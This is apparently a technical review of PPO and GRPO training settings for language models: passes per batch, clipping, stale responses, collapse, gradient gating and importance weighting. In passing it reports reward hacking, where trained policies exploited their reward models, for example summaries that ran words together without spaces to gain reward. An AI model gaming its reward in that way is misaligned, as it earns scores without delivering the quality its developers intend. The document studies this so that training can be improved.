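Tian, Xie and Wei reached almost the opposite conclusion with a method called μ-GRPO, which divides training into a few long stages. In each stage, the program generates enough responses for about a thousand updates, trains on each response once, and only then copies the new weights to the generating policy. The method also uses a wide clipping range and a rule for dropping harmful responses.

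μ-GRPO matched standard GRPO on four of five models and took less time. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its average accuracy was 48.0%, compared with 47.3% for GRPO with four updates per batch. The protections were essential, since GRPO with the usual clipping range had fallen well behind in stages this long.

Splitting a batch into many minibatches saves time because the program switches between generating and training less often. The number of responses stays the same: each update uses 256, so 4,096 updates need about a million. With four updates per batch, those 4,096 updates take 1,024 generation phases, compared with four phases at 1,024 updates per batch. μ-GRPO therefore waits far less often for the longest responses to finish.

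Long stages have a drawback that no clipping rule can remove, because all the responses in a stage come from the policy as it was when the stage began. If the policy couldn't solve a problem then, all eight of its responses will usually be wrong and contribute nothing. The model may become able to solve the problem a hundred updates later, but the program won't generate new attempts until the next stage. Long stages therefore hurt a quickly improving model more than one that is already close to its best.

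### Why the findings differ

Splitting a batch into two minibatches did no harm in Mistral's experiment, but training failed for Zheng and colleagues' model when they did the same without a clip. μ-GRPO worked with about a thousand minibatches. The number of updates per batch therefore doesn't predict the result by itself.

With four updates per batch, clipping hardly mattered for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Jin, Gao and colleagues removed it completely and got 45.0% on their five benchmarks, the same as with the usual bounds. But Tian, Xie and Wei found that a clipping range suitable for four updates can be wrong for a thousand.

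The model and the software also affect when clipping is needed. Zheng and colleagues needed it with only two updates, but changes in which experts their model used and low-precision generation both widened the gap between the policy that generated the responses and the current one.

The learning rate determines how far apart the policies move, but no single limit on the product of learning rate and number of updates fits all the experiments. Song and colleagues' runs collapsed at a product that Jin, Gao and colleagues' four-update run exceeded, yet accuracy in the four-update run held up on average. With 1,024 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the product would be hundreds of times the level at which Song and colleagues' runs collapsed.

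Finally, the experiments measured different things. Mistral's researchers looked at training reward, which Jin, Gao and colleagues found can rise while test accuracy barely changes. If performance collapses after the best checkpoint, the collapse affects only scores taken from the last one. Zhang, Fu and colleagues would have preferred 16 updates if they had stopped early.

### What a fair comparison requires

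A comparison between different numbers of updates per batch depends on what is held fixed. If two runs use the same number of responses, the comparison shows which one learns more from them. But the run with smaller minibatches also makes more updates, so it may do better simply because its weights move further. If two runs make the same number of updates in total, the run with smaller minibatches uses fewer responses and will probably do worse than it would with as many responses as the other run. Plotting accuracy against both responses and updates avoids having to choose, and plotting it against time shows whether either method is worth using.

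The control run should generate new responses before every update and use the same minibatch size as the run it is compared with. For eight minibatches of 1,024, the control is a series of separate batches of 1,024, as in Mistral's experiment. A single update on all 8,192 responses is also worth running to see whether splitting is better than the simplest alternative, but it can't isolate the effect of old responses.

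The learning rate needs separate tuning for each design. A rate that suits one large update is often too high for eight small ones, so using the same rate for both may put the split batch at a disadvantage. Using an eighth of the rate can also be unfair, since the smaller steps may make the model learn too slowly. Trying three or four rates for each design and comparing the best results takes more compute, but without it the experiment mostly measures which design the original rate suits.

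Changing the minibatch size can also affect other settings. Mistral's version of GRPO rescales advantages using the mean and standard deviation of each minibatch, so a smaller minibatch gives noisier advantages as well as a noisier gradient. Computing this scale once for the whole batch would remove the difference. The program should also report batch and minibatch sizes in responses, since a size counted in prompts can be eight or 16 times smaller.

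A few quick checks can catch setup errors before a long run. At the first minibatch of a new batch, every ratio should be 1 and the clip should remove no gradients. If some ratios are far from 1, the generating and training software compute different probabilities from the same weights, or the generating GPUs have kept old weights. Over the following minibatches, the ratios should spread out gradually. Recording the spread and the share of clipped tokens for each minibatch position shows where later minibatches start to become less useful, which an average over the whole batch can't show.

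Reliable results also need several random seeds and enough test questions. AIME has only 30 questions per year, so a change on two of them moves the score by almost seven percentage points. The developer should decide in advance how long the runs will be and what counts as failure, including a fall in test accuracy as well as a fall in entropy. Reporting both the best and the final checkpoint helps show whether a run learned less or learned well and then collapsed.

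## Do further passes over the same responses help?

A second pass uses every response in the batch to compute gradients again, with the same rewards and advantages. Developers often publish the number of passes they used but rarely publish a comparison with other numbers, so there is little direct evidence on whether further passes help.

### What developers chose

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 on human preferences to follow instructions, producing InstructGPT. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train a 13-billion-parameter chat model on preferences. In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained models to shop in a simulated online store (WebShop) and solve a box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban), where the environment computes the reward.

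The table compares their PPO settings with others. The last column shows the number of new responses the model generates per update, which is the batch size divided by the number of updates.

| Recipe | Reward | Responses per batch | Responses per minibatch | Passes | Updates per batch | New responses per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* | preferences | 512 | 512 | 4 | 4 | 128 |
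| Ouyang and colleagues | preferences | 512 | 64 | 1 | 8 | 64 |
| *AlpacaFarm* | preferences | 512 | 256 | 2 | 4 | 128 |
| *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* | preferences | 512 | 32 | 4 | 64 | 8 |
| Ivison and colleagues | preferences | 64 | 64 | 1 | 1 | 64 |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues, WebShop | automatic | 256 | 64 | 1 | 4 | 64 |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues, Sokoban | automatic | 512 | 128 | 1 | 4 | 128 |
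| Zhang, Fu and colleagues | automatic | 8,192 | 1,024 | 1 | 8 | 1,024 |
| Li, Li and colleagues | automatic | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 | 1 | 1,024 |

(The sizes for Zhang, Fu and colleagues assume that they counted batches in prompts, with 16 responses each.)

The recipes for automatic rewards all use one pass over the responses. Mistral's researchers also chose one update per batch for their reasoning models. Miao and colleagues write that production systems for verifiable rewards have overwhelmingly gone back to a single update per response. The preference recipes use one to four passes.

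The four-pass setting is probably the oldest. According to *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, its PPO setup, apart from the learning rate, closely follows the one Stiennon and colleagues used at OpenAI in 2020 to train summarization models. Ouyang and colleagues also built on that work to train InstructGPT, but they made one pass over eight minibatches. If the 2020 models were trained with four passes, OpenAI dropped the extra passes within two years. The description of InstructGPT's training gives no reason for the choice.

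More passes don't necessarily mean more updates per new response. InstructGPT made one pass over its responses, with one update for every 64 new responses. The summarization recipe made four passes, but each update used all 512 responses, so it made one update for every 128 new responses. Among the preference recipes, only the synthetic-feedback one makes many updates for each new response.

A published recipe shows that a setting worked, but not that it worked better than the alternatives. The best 6.9-billion-parameter model in the summarization reproduction trained with four passes, and a GPT model acting as judge preferred its summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The largest InstructGPT model trained with one pass, and OpenAI's labelers preferred its answers to those of GPT-3 85% of the time. These win rates don't show which number of passes is better, because they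 were measured on different tasks and against different baselines.

Other parts of a training recipe can also hide the effect of the passes. Ouyang and colleagues kept a moving average of the weights, which smooths out noisy updates, and mixed in gradients from pretraining text, which held the model close to its earlier behaviour. A developer who copies only their eight minibatches and single pass may get a less stable run.

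Developers also choose settings for reasons other than final quality. *AlpacaFarm* reports tuning for stability and short training time, so that experiments would reliably finish on a tight budget. Its two passes may be the fastest setting that trained stably. People also seldom publish recipes whose training collapsed, so published settings don't show how often four passes fail.

### Repeating a batch or splitting it

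A developer with 512 responses who wants four updates can make four passes over the whole batch, or one pass over four minibatches of 128. The two methods are closer than they look. Let g_k be the gradient from minibatch k, ḡ the gradient from the whole batch, M the number of updates and η the learning rate. If the steps are small enough that the gradients barely change while the batch is in use, and the optimizer simply follows the gradient, the total change in the weights is

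$$\underbrace{\eta M \bar g}_{M \text{ passes}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{\eta \sum_{k=1}^{M} g_k = \eta M \bar g}_{\text{one pass, } M \text{ minibatches}}$$

The result is the same because the minibatch gradients average to the whole-batch gradient. However, four passes run 2,048 responses through the forward and backward computation, while the single split pass runs only 512.

The same approximation shows how much noise enters the model's updates. Suppose the random error in a gradient from 64 responses is as large as the useful part. With more responses, the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of their number. Errors from different responses partly cancel when the steps are added up, but repeating a batch adds the same error in full on every pass.

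| Four updates made from | Responses generated | Responses processed in training | Useful movement | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four passes over 64 responses | 64 | 256 | 4 | 4.0 |
| One pass over four minibatches of 64 | 256 | 256 | 4 | 2.0 |
| One pass over four minibatches of 128 | 512 | 512 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Four passes over 512 responses | 512 | 2,048 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Four new batches of 512 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 4 | 0.7 |

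Repeated passes are therefore much riskier with a small batch. Four passes over 64 responses move the weights as far in a random direction as in the useful one, while with 512 responses the random movement is about a third of the useful movement.

The third and fourth rows are no longer equal under AdamW, because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, including the noise. Gradients from 128 responses are noisier than gradients from 512, so AdamW scales down their useful part more. At the same learning rate, four full passes will usually move the model further in the direction that improves the objective on the batch than one split pass will. This can look like faster learning per response even when a higher learning rate would have done the same for the split pass.

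Small minibatches can also make training unstable, a problem that extra passes avoid. *AlpacaFarm* reports this instability when advantages were normalized within each small minibatch, and fixed it by normalizing them once over the whole batch.

The approximation also leaves out what changes between passes. By the third pass, the clip has removed the gradients of tokens whose probabilities have already moved far enough, so the update concentrates on the other tokens, as PPO's designers intended. But the advantages were estimated for the policy that generated the responses, so they become more outdated with each pass. The equations don't determine which effect is larger.

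### Several passes on preference rewards

Ivison and colleagues are the main source for the advice that PPO for language models should make only one pass over each batch of responses. They started from TÜLU 2 13B, an open chat model, and used batches of 64 prompts with one response each. They made one update per batch, or about 950 in a run over 60,908 prompts. In pilot experiments on two preference datasets, they also took several steps on the same responses. They report that several passes destabilized PPO, so they used one.

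They report this in one sentence, without a curve or a score, so a reader can't tell how many passes they tried, whether they lowered the learning rate to compensate, or whether "destabilized" means a slightly lower score or a ruined model. Their default batch was also very small, and repetition adds the most noise to small batches. The finding is credible, since they ran the experiments and had no reason to prefer one pass, but it is weak evidence about a batch of 512.

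The same group also trained for up to three epochs over the set of prompts, and found that going beyond one epoch didn't help and occasionally made training collapse entirely. This finding is better documented and easy to confuse with the previous one, but the model generated new responses each time it returned to a prompt, so reusing responses didn't cause the collapse.

The experiment by Ivison and colleagues still matters for judging reuse, because it shows that more updates can hurt even when every response is new. They tracked one model over three epochs. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges chat answers, kept rising. Its score on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow precise instructions, was best after half an epoch, and its score on school mathematics problems peaked after one epoch. The model had learned to get high scores from its reward model, which imitated GPT-4's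 preferences, at the expense of other skills. If four passes over the same responses lowered the same scores, the cause could be the repetition or the fourfold increase in updates against an imperfect reward model. A run with equally many updates on new responses would distinguish these causes.

Ivison and colleagues would have saved a lot of time if reuse had worked. Generation took more than 95% of their training time, and the default run lasted 60 hours. Training needed about 900 updates to converge. With four passes over the same responses, they would have needed only a quarter as many responses for those updates. If generation took 57 of the 60 hours, the run would have taken about 17 hours.

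They instead saved time by enlarging the batch, because generating 512 responses at once took only slightly longer than generating 64. They went through the larger batch once in minibatches of 64. This cut the run from 60 hours to 12, but the average score across their benchmarks fell from 61.7 to 61.1. They considered even this loss too large and kept the slower setup for all other experiments.

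Ivison and colleagues got the enlarged batch to work only after a fix that is also relevant to multiple passes. At first, they computed the old log-probabilities and the value model's predictions once for the whole batch, as most PPO code does, and training became severely unstable. They found that the value model was learning too slowly to give the policy reliable advantages. Recomputing both quantities just before training on each minibatch fixed the problem.

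Recomputing the old log-probabilities just before every update would be dangerous with several passes, because every importance ratio would be 1 and the clip would never act. This matters little in a single pass, since each response contributes to only one update. With four passes, the program would push the probabilities of the same tokens in the same direction four times, and the clip would not limit the total change.

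They also tried to recover the lost 0.6 points by generating more responses per prompt. With 256 prompts and four responses each, the score was 61.4 and the run took 32 hours. They attribute the recovery to the larger gradient batches, of 256 responses instead of 64. But this run also made four updates per batch instead of eight, so the model trained on fresher responses. Both changes could have helped. A difference of 0.3 points between single scores could also be noise.

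The value model could also explain why several passes failed. An error in its predictions gives some tokens the wrong advantage, and each pass trains on that wrong advantage again. Extra passes also train the value model more, which should help if it learns too slowly, but networks of this kind can overfit quickly. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model, which is also a language model that outputs a number, quickly got worse on new data when they trained it for more than one epoch on the same human comparisons. The two cases are only loosely comparable, because a value model trains on new responses in every batch, while the reward model's comparisons never changed.

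### Smaller minibatches before more passes

Li, Zhou and colleagues tested smaller minibatches and more passes while keeping the amount of generation fixed, starting from a single update on a batch of 32 responses. They used a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with long reasoning switched on. They recommend reducing the minibatch size first, because reusing the same data many times risks overfitting. Their main experiments all make one pass over four minibatches.

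This is the right comparison for the question, since both options get extra updates from the same responses. However, the paper reports the outcome only as advice. Its plots for this part of the work cover other settings, such as the number of responses per prompt, so the size of the difference is unknown.

The test conditions were also unusual. With long reasoning on, the model barely learned WebShop. GRPO runs crashed, and the two kinds of PPO ended with rewards of 0.54 and 0.55, compared with 0.77 and 0.80 when the same model trained without long reasoning. Li, Zhou and colleagues also found that slight changes to the learning rates could destabilize training or make it fail completely. An extra pass has an effect similar to raising the learning rate, so it could fail in such a setup for that reason alone.

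Splitting a batch adds almost no training time, so their advice to try it first would still be sound even if extra passes worked equally well on the same responses. But a batch of 32 split into four minibatches leaves only eight responses in each. A developer who already uses very small minibatches can't split much further, and extra passes are then the only way to get more updates without generating more text.

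### One, two, three and four uses under GRPO

Miao and colleagues ran the clearest test of reusing responses. They trained models with GRPO on verifiable rewards and made a fixed number of updates, from one to four, on each batch. Every update on a batch used the same responses, so each response was used once per update.

With more passes over each batch of responses, the model learned faster at first and then collapsed. With fewer passes, training stayed stable but the model learned less per generated response. No fixed number of passes gave both fast learning and stability. A method that stops reusing a batch when the gradients suggest a risk of collapse did better than every fixed number tested.

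They also compared four fixed uses with a single use on a wider set of tasks: mathematics, the simulated household tasks of ALFWorld, WebShop, and question answering with a search engine. On each task they trained two Qwen models, one with four billion parameters and one with seven billion. Performance showed the same rise and fall throughout, and often began to fall before reaching the final level of the single-use run.

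Stopping the fast run at its peak is therefore not a reliable remedy. When the run collapses before passing the slow run's final score, its best model is worse than the one trained by using each response once. Stopping at the peak may still suit someone with very little compute, because the fast run reaches its peak after fewer responses.

The quick start shows that the model could still learn from the repeated responses. An extra pass can help a lot early in training and do harm later, so any estimate from the first hundred batches will overstate the benefit of reuse.

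However, at the same learning rate, four uses also let the weights move up to four times as far on each batch. A single-use run with a higher learning rate might also learn quickly and then collapse. Four uses at a quarter of the learning rate might be stable, though perhaps no faster than one use. Comparing fixed numbers of uses at one learning rate therefore can't separate the effect of reuse from the effect of larger weight changes.

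Miao and colleagues offer a partial control in their full-length single-use runs, where the output layer never showed a surge. They conclude that reuse caused the collapse, not the larger number of updates. The control makes it unlikely that the model breaks after a certain total number of updates, but it doesn't test how far the model can safely move on one batch.

Jin, Gao and colleagues made four updates per batch by splitting it, as did Tian, Xie and Wei in their ordinary GRPO runs. By the fourth update, their models were as many steps from the policy that generated the responses as a model on its fourth use of a batch. Both groups trained a model of similar size on mathematics, but neither saw the kind of collapse that Miao and colleagues describe. If the age of the responses alone caused the collapse, the split-batch runs should have collapsed too, so repetition is probably part of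 the cause. The models and some of the settings differed, though, so this is far from proof.

The collapse also can't depend on a value model, because GRPO has none. This weakens the idea that a slow value model fully explains the instability with preference rewards. Miao and colleagues analysed only GRPO's objective and left standard PPO to future work, so PPO with a value model may fail in a different way or after a different number of passes.

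### Why four passes worked for summaries

The summarization recipe has the same structure as the GRPO runs that collapsed. Each update uses the whole batch, and the program goes through the batch four times. Yet *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* reports good results for models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each size. The win rate rose with model size, and the two larger models beat a 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released.

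The learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁶, three times the rate that Ivison and colleagues used, so a low learning rate doesn't explain this. The table compares the recipes by learning rate times updates per batch, which roughly caps how far the weights can move on each batch.

| Recipe | Peak learning rate | Updates per batch | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AlpacaFarm* | 10⁻⁵ | 4 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
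| Li, Zhou and colleagues | 10⁻⁶ | 4 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Ivison and colleagues | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Li, Li and colleagues | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 10⁻⁶ |

The two recipes with several passes allow the most movement per batch, at least at the start of training, since both lower the learning rate later. The summarization recipe's product is almost four times the level at which every mathematics run by Song and colleagues collapsed, and *AlpacaFarm*'s is more than twelve times as high.

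Short responses are a more convincing explanation. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, and the error from leaving out the earlier tokens' ratios grows with length. With the same drift per token that gave a typical product of 1/150 for a 4,000-token answer, the typical product for a 53-token summary is about 0.94, and roughly two-thirds of summaries have a product between 0.65 and 1.35. Drift that makes PPO's weights badly wrong for a long mathematical argument therefore hardly matters for a summary. Short responses also contain fewer rare tokens that could develop extreme ratios. *AlpacaFarm*'s responses were also short, under 300 tokens.

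The batch of 512 responses also helps because every update averages over all of them. This makes the repeated noise much smaller than in several passes over 64 responses.

The penalty for moving away from the reference model probably helped less than one might expect. The summarization recipe uses a coefficient of 0.05, while the GRPO objective that Miao and colleagues analyse has no such penalty. But the penalty is part of the rewards, so it stays fixed through all four passes, however far the policy moves. It reflects that movement only after the model writes new responses, so it can keep the policy from drifting away slowly over many batches but not from moving away suddenly within one.

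It didn't always prevent the slow departure either. In two of the runs with the smallest model, the KL divergence from the starting model reached about 50 and 85. These runs earned more total reward, even after the penalty, but the GPT judge preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The model had begun to run words together without spaces, which the reward model apparently scored highly. There were no matching runs with one pass, so it is unclear whether four passes made this more likely. *AlpacaFarm* had a milder version of the same problem, with performance typically peaking very early in training.

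### How strong the case for one pass is

For GRPO on long answers with verifiable rewards, there is good evidence against using a fixed four passes. It comes from curves for two models and four kinds of tasks, and it agrees with what most developers do. The evidence against two passes is much weaker. Miao and colleagues describe small numbers of uses as stable, and the drawback they mention is slower learning, not lower final quality. A developer whose run spends most of its time on generation could reasonably test two passes.

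For preference rewards, the case for one pass rests mainly on a single sentence from Ivison and colleagues. The summarization reproduction trained good models with four passes, and *AlpacaFarm* did so with two, so "PPO for language models needs a single pass" is too broad as a rule. These results don't refute the sentence, because the batches were eight times as large as those Ivison and colleagues used, and the summaries were far shorter than the 1,024 tokens they allowed.

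The strongest evidence that repetition can be harmless comes from Arnal and colleagues, whose model used each response about 3.4 times on average with no loss of accuracy. Their program mixed old responses with new ones, so the model trained on other responses between two uses of the same one, which could cancel some of the noise from the first use. It is unclear how much this spacing explains the difference between their results and those of Miao and colleagues, because the two groups used different software and settings.

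An experiment to settle the question would compare three ways of making four updates: four passes over 512 responses, one pass over four minibatches of 128, and one pass over each of four new batches of 512. Each design would need its own learning rate. Comparing the first two would show the effect of repetition when the amount of generation is the same, and the third would show how much new responses help. Running all three on short summaries and on long mathematical answers, with the same model and PPO code, would also help show whether response length explains why four passes succeeded in one field and failed in the other. For the summaries, the final comparison should use human judges or a separate model, since a higher score from the reward model may only mean that the policy has learned to exploit it.

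## What allows a batch to be used more often without collapse?

GRPO runs that made four passes over every batch learned quickly and then collapsed, while runs with one pass were stable but needed more responses. Researchers have tried to keep the speed and avoid the collapse by stopping training on a batch when further updates become risky, weighting old responses more accurately, giving the extra passes only to the value model, or spreading old responses over later batches.

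### Stopping in time

PPO programs for simulated robots often stop training on a batch early when the policy has moved too far. *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, OpenAI's 2018 teaching material, allows up to 80 policy updates on each batch. Before each update, its code estimates the KL divergence between the policy that generated the batch and the current one, and it stops training the policy on that batch if the estimate is above 0.015 per action. A batch therefore gets more updates when it moves the policy slowly.

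The same limit would be far too loose for long answers, because the divergence adds up over the tokens. At 0.015 per token, a 4,000-token response has a total divergence of 60, so the current policy would typically be e⁶⁰ times less likely to write it than the generating policy was. A developer would need a much lower limit, adjusted to the length of the responses.

When Miao and colleagues followed the KL estimate through a collapse, it showed no clear jump. A fixed limit doesn't need a jump, so it might still have stopped that run in time, but they chose to watch the gradient of the output layer, which did jump. Their method, *dynamic gradient gating*, makes up to four updates on each batch and checks every gradient before using it:

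1. The program computes the gradient for the next update and measures g_t, the sum of the squares of all the entries in the output layer's part of it.
2. It subtracts the value from the previous update to get the change, Δg_t = g_t − g_{t−1}. A slow rise over many updates therefore doesn't count as a jump.
3. It compares the change with the running mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t of recent changes, with a tiny constant ε to avoid dividing by zero:

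$$z_t = \frac{\Delta g_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t + \varepsilon}$$

4. If z_t is at or below a threshold τ, the optimizer takes its step and the program continues with the same batch.
5. If z_t is above τ, the program sets the whole gradient to zero before the optimizer receives it, abandons the batch and generates a new one.

Suppose recent changes average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and g_t rises from 0.50 to 0.53. Then z_t is 1.5, and the program stops reusing the batch. It has to discard the gradient before it reaches the optimizer, because AdamW's running average would otherwise carry it into many later steps. The updates already made on the batch stay in the weights, as they do with the KL-based stop.

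Miao and colleagues trained a model using each response once until its performance levelled off, then measured how many responses and how much time the gated run needed to reach the same level. The table shows the factors by which gating reduced each.

| Task | Qwen3-4B, responses | Qwen3-4B, time | Qwen2.5-7B, responses | Qwen2.5-7B, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.64 | 1.45 | 2.93 | 1.37 |
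| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 2.50 | 2.14 | 2.17 | 1.90 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 2.00 | 1.31 | 2.88 | 1.81 |
| Questions answered with a search engine | 2.24 | 1.82 | 2.19 | 1.64 |

Gating reduced the number of generated responses by a factor of 2.00 to 2.93 and the time by a factor of 1.31 to 2.14. Final performance was slightly higher than with single use, and none of the gated runs collapsed. If the gated and single-use runs made the same total number of updates, these savings imply that the seven-billion-parameter model's single-use runs spent about 41% of their time generating responses on mathematics and 88% on ALFWorld.

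Miao and colleagues tested thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, which are low for an alarm. If the changes followed a normal distribution, z_t would be above 0.5 in about 31% of updates even when nothing was wrong. A batch whose first update always went through would then get about 2.5 updates on average, which is close to the measured savings. The gate may therefore work partly by making two or three updates on a typical batch. It did better than a fixed count of one, two, three or four updates per batch, so the timing of the stop probably matters too. A control that stopped equally often but at random would show how much the timing matters.

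Miao and colleagues recommend starting with a low threshold, because one that is too low reduces reuse somewhat, while one that is too high lets harmful gradients through. With the gate in place, allowing four, six or eight updates made little difference. They tested these settings on one model and one mathematics benchmark, and all their runs used GRPO.

### What the theorem guarantees

Miao and colleagues also prove that a large gradient in the output layer implies that the policy has drifted. One token's contribution to that gradient has the squared size

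$$r^2 \, \hat A^2 \, \lVert e_a - \pi_\theta \rVert^2 \, \lVert h \rVert^2$$

Here r is the token's importance ratio and Â its advantage. The vector h is the input to the output layer, and e_a − π_θ is the gap between putting all the probability on the chosen token and the model's actual probabilities. The whole gradient G is an average over tokens, so its squared size is at most the average of r² times the largest value that the other three factors reach in the batch. Miao and colleagues call this largest value c_max. The average of r² − 1 is an estimate of the *chi-squared divergence*, another measure of the distance between two policies, so

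$$\hat\chi^2 \ge \frac{\lVert G \rVert^2}{c_{\max}} - 1$$

c_max varies from batch to batch because a single extreme token sets it. If one response in a group of 16 is right, its squared advantage is 15, but if eight are right, every squared advantage is 1. The same gradient can therefore imply very different amounts of drift in two batches.

The bound is also very loose. It is positive only if the squared size of the whole gradient is above c_max. The squared gap is at most 0.0002 for a token with a probability of 0.99, but it can approach 2 for a very unlikely token. Most tokens in a batch are close to certain, and their gradients partly cancel, so in ordinary training the squared size of the average gradient will be far below c_max and the bound will guarantee nothing. The evidence for the gate therefore comes from the experiments.

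The theorem shows that a large gradient implies drift, but a policy can also drift without a large gradient, for example when clipping has already removed the gradients of the tokens that moved most. A batch is therefore not necessarily safe to reuse just because the gate hasn't triggered.

A second theorem gives a reason to focus on the output layer. For any layer below it, the squared gradient from one token is at most C/(1 − p)² times that of the output layer, where p is the token's current probability. Miao and colleagues measured C in models from 1.5 to 235 billion parameters and found a median below 0.1. For an unlikely token, each lower layer therefore typically gets less than about a tenth of the output layer's squared gradient. For a token with a probability of 0.99, the bound is 10,000 times looser, which is too loose to be useful.

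### Weights that include the earlier text

PPO weights each token by its own ratio and leaves out the ratios of the tokens before it, which matters more as the response gets longer. The full product is too noisy to use, so Lei and colleagues replace it with one number. Their *minimum prefix ratio* multiplies a token's ratio by the smallest ratio among the tokens before it:

$$\text{weight}_t = r_t \times \min_{i<t} r_i$$

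The rule takes the smallest ratio of new to old token probability so far in the response, caps it at 5, and multiplies it by the advantage and the gradient of the log-probability. If updates have made one early token 50 times less likely, every later token gets at most a fiftieth of its usual weight. μ-GRPO's masking rule removes such tokens completely, while this rule reduces their weight in proportion to the ratio.

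The minimum is only a rough substitute for the product because it detects one large local change but misses the combined effect of many small ones. If the logarithms of the ratios have a standard deviation of 0.05, the smallest of 4,000 ratios is typically about 0.83, while their product is typically about 1/150. The minimum also doesn't detect when a response has become more probable.

Lei and colleagues compared the minimum token ratio with other statistics on the eight-billion-parameter model, using responses that were 64 to 79 updates old. The minimum gave an average score of 58.3%, compared with 57.3% for the geometric mean of the ratios, 54.0% for the arithmetic mean and 52.7% for the full product. They suggest that averaging dilutes the signal from one badly mismatched token.

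*Group sequence policy optimization* (GSPO), which Alibaba's Qwen team proposed in 2025, gives all tokens in a response the same ratio, the geometric mean of their individual ratios:

$$s = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right)^{1/T}$$

GSPO's clip has much narrower bounds, with ε = 0.002 in Lei and colleagues' runs, and it keeps or removes the gradient of a whole response. The logarithm of s is the response's average log-ratio, which is the usual KL estimate with its sign reversed, so a response falls below the lower bound of 0.998 when its estimated KL divergence is above about 0.002 per token. The lower bound removes gradients only for responses with negative advantages, so for those responses GSPO works like a KL-based stop applied to each one separately.

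The table shows average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-8B-Base. All runs made 16 updates per batch, and some used each batch only after a delay. CISPO weights each token by its own ratio, up to a cap, and M2PO is a clipping rule designed for old responses.

| Method | 0 to 15 updates old | 32 to 47 updates old | 64 to 79 updates old |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.8% | 46.4% | 47.0% |
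| GSPO | 59.2% | 50.0% | 48.2% |
| CISPO | 58.7% | 56.8% | 56.6% |
| M2PO | 58.5% | 58.7% | 56.9% |
| Minimum prefix ratio | 59.3% | 59.4% | 58.3% |

GSPO did well with fairly fresh responses but lost about ten points with old ones. Its narrow bounds may explain this, since a small drift in every token is enough to push most responses outside them. The minimum prefix ratio lost almost nothing, scoring 57.2% even with responses 256 to 271 updates old.

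The differences between the best methods are small. The minimum prefix ratio was 0.7 points ahead of M2PO at the middle delay and 0.5 points ahead on a 14-billion-parameter model, and both gaps could be noise. The experiment also tests old responses, not repeated ones. Better weights correct for changes in the policy since the responses were generated, but they can't correct for rewarding the same lucky answer four times, so these results may not carry over to several passes over the same batch.

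### Treating some old tokens as new

*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses rejection sampling, which turns samples from one distribution into samples from another by discarding some of them. At each position, the program finds M, the largest ratio of any possible next token. It then accepts the response's token, whose ratio is r, with probability r/M. The accepted tokens follow exactly the current policy's distribution given the same preceding text. *Selective importance sampling* gives each accepted token a weight of 1 and each rejected token its ordinary ratio.

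M takes a lot of computation over the whole vocabulary, so the program computes it over only the ten tokens to which the generating policy gave the highest probability. This adds about 1% to the time of a training step. Tokens outside the ten keep their ordinary ratios.

Li and colleagues argue that giving accepted tokens a weight of 1 introduces no bias because those tokens already follow the current policy. This is true of the accepted tokens alone, but the gradient also includes the rejected ones. Suppose a token has a ratio of 1.2 and M is 1.5. The program accepts it 80% of the time with weight 1 and rejects it 20% of the time with weight 1.2, so its average weight is 1.04, but an unbiased estimate needs 1.2. A token with a ratio of 0.5 gets an average weight of 0.67 instead of 0.5. The method therefore pulls the weights towards 1, which reduces noise but adds some bias.

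This helps with bad tokens that have become much more probable, whose gradients PPO's clip doesn't limit. If such a token has the largest ratio at its position, the program always accepts it, and its weight falls from, say, 10 to 1. But a token that started with a probability of 0.0001 will rarely be among the ten most likely, so the rare tokens that cause the most concern usually keep their large ratios. The test also covers only the next token, so it doesn't restore the missing product of earlier ratios.

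The method improved every algorithm that Li and colleagues combined it with. On four mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3-8B-Base, it raised GRPO's average score from 49.1% to 52.6%, DAPO's (the recipe with a higher upper clipping bound) from 51.2% to 55.1%, and GSPO's by 1.1 points. CISPO, which only caps the weights, scored 54.4% in the same comparison, so a much simpler rule achieved most of the gain.

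They then varied the number of updates per batch on the same model and measured accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. Accuracy fell as the number rose from 4 to 8 and 16, with or without selective importance sampling, but at each number GRPO, DAPO and GSPO all did better with it. The method therefore made heavy use of a batch less harmful but didn't stop the decline. Li and colleagues describe this as reusing responses, but they count minibatch updates, so the experiment may have split each batch into more minibatches without repeating any response.

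### More passes for the value model only

The value model can probably tolerate more passes over a batch than the policy, because it is trained by regression to reduce the squared error between its predictions and fixed targets.

A squared error reaches its minimum when the prediction equals the target. The gradient is then zero, so further passes don't change the prediction. The policy's objective has no such minimum for a token with a negative advantage, so each pass lowers the token's probability further until the clip removes the gradient. Without the clip, the probability would keep falling.

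Old text also does less damage to the value model's regression than to the policy gradient. If the policy no longer writes a certain opening, the value model can still learn a correct prediction for it, though that prediction is no longer needed. The policy gradient estimates an average over text that the current policy would write, so text it would no longer write distorts the estimate. The value model's targets do go out of date as the policy improves, but usually only modestly within one batch.

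With extra passes, a value model with billions of parameters can also memorize which of 512 responses were right. Its error on those responses then becomes very small, but its predictions for new prompts get worse, and PPO uses those predictions on the next batch. A developer can check for this by measuring the value model's error on each new batch before training on it.

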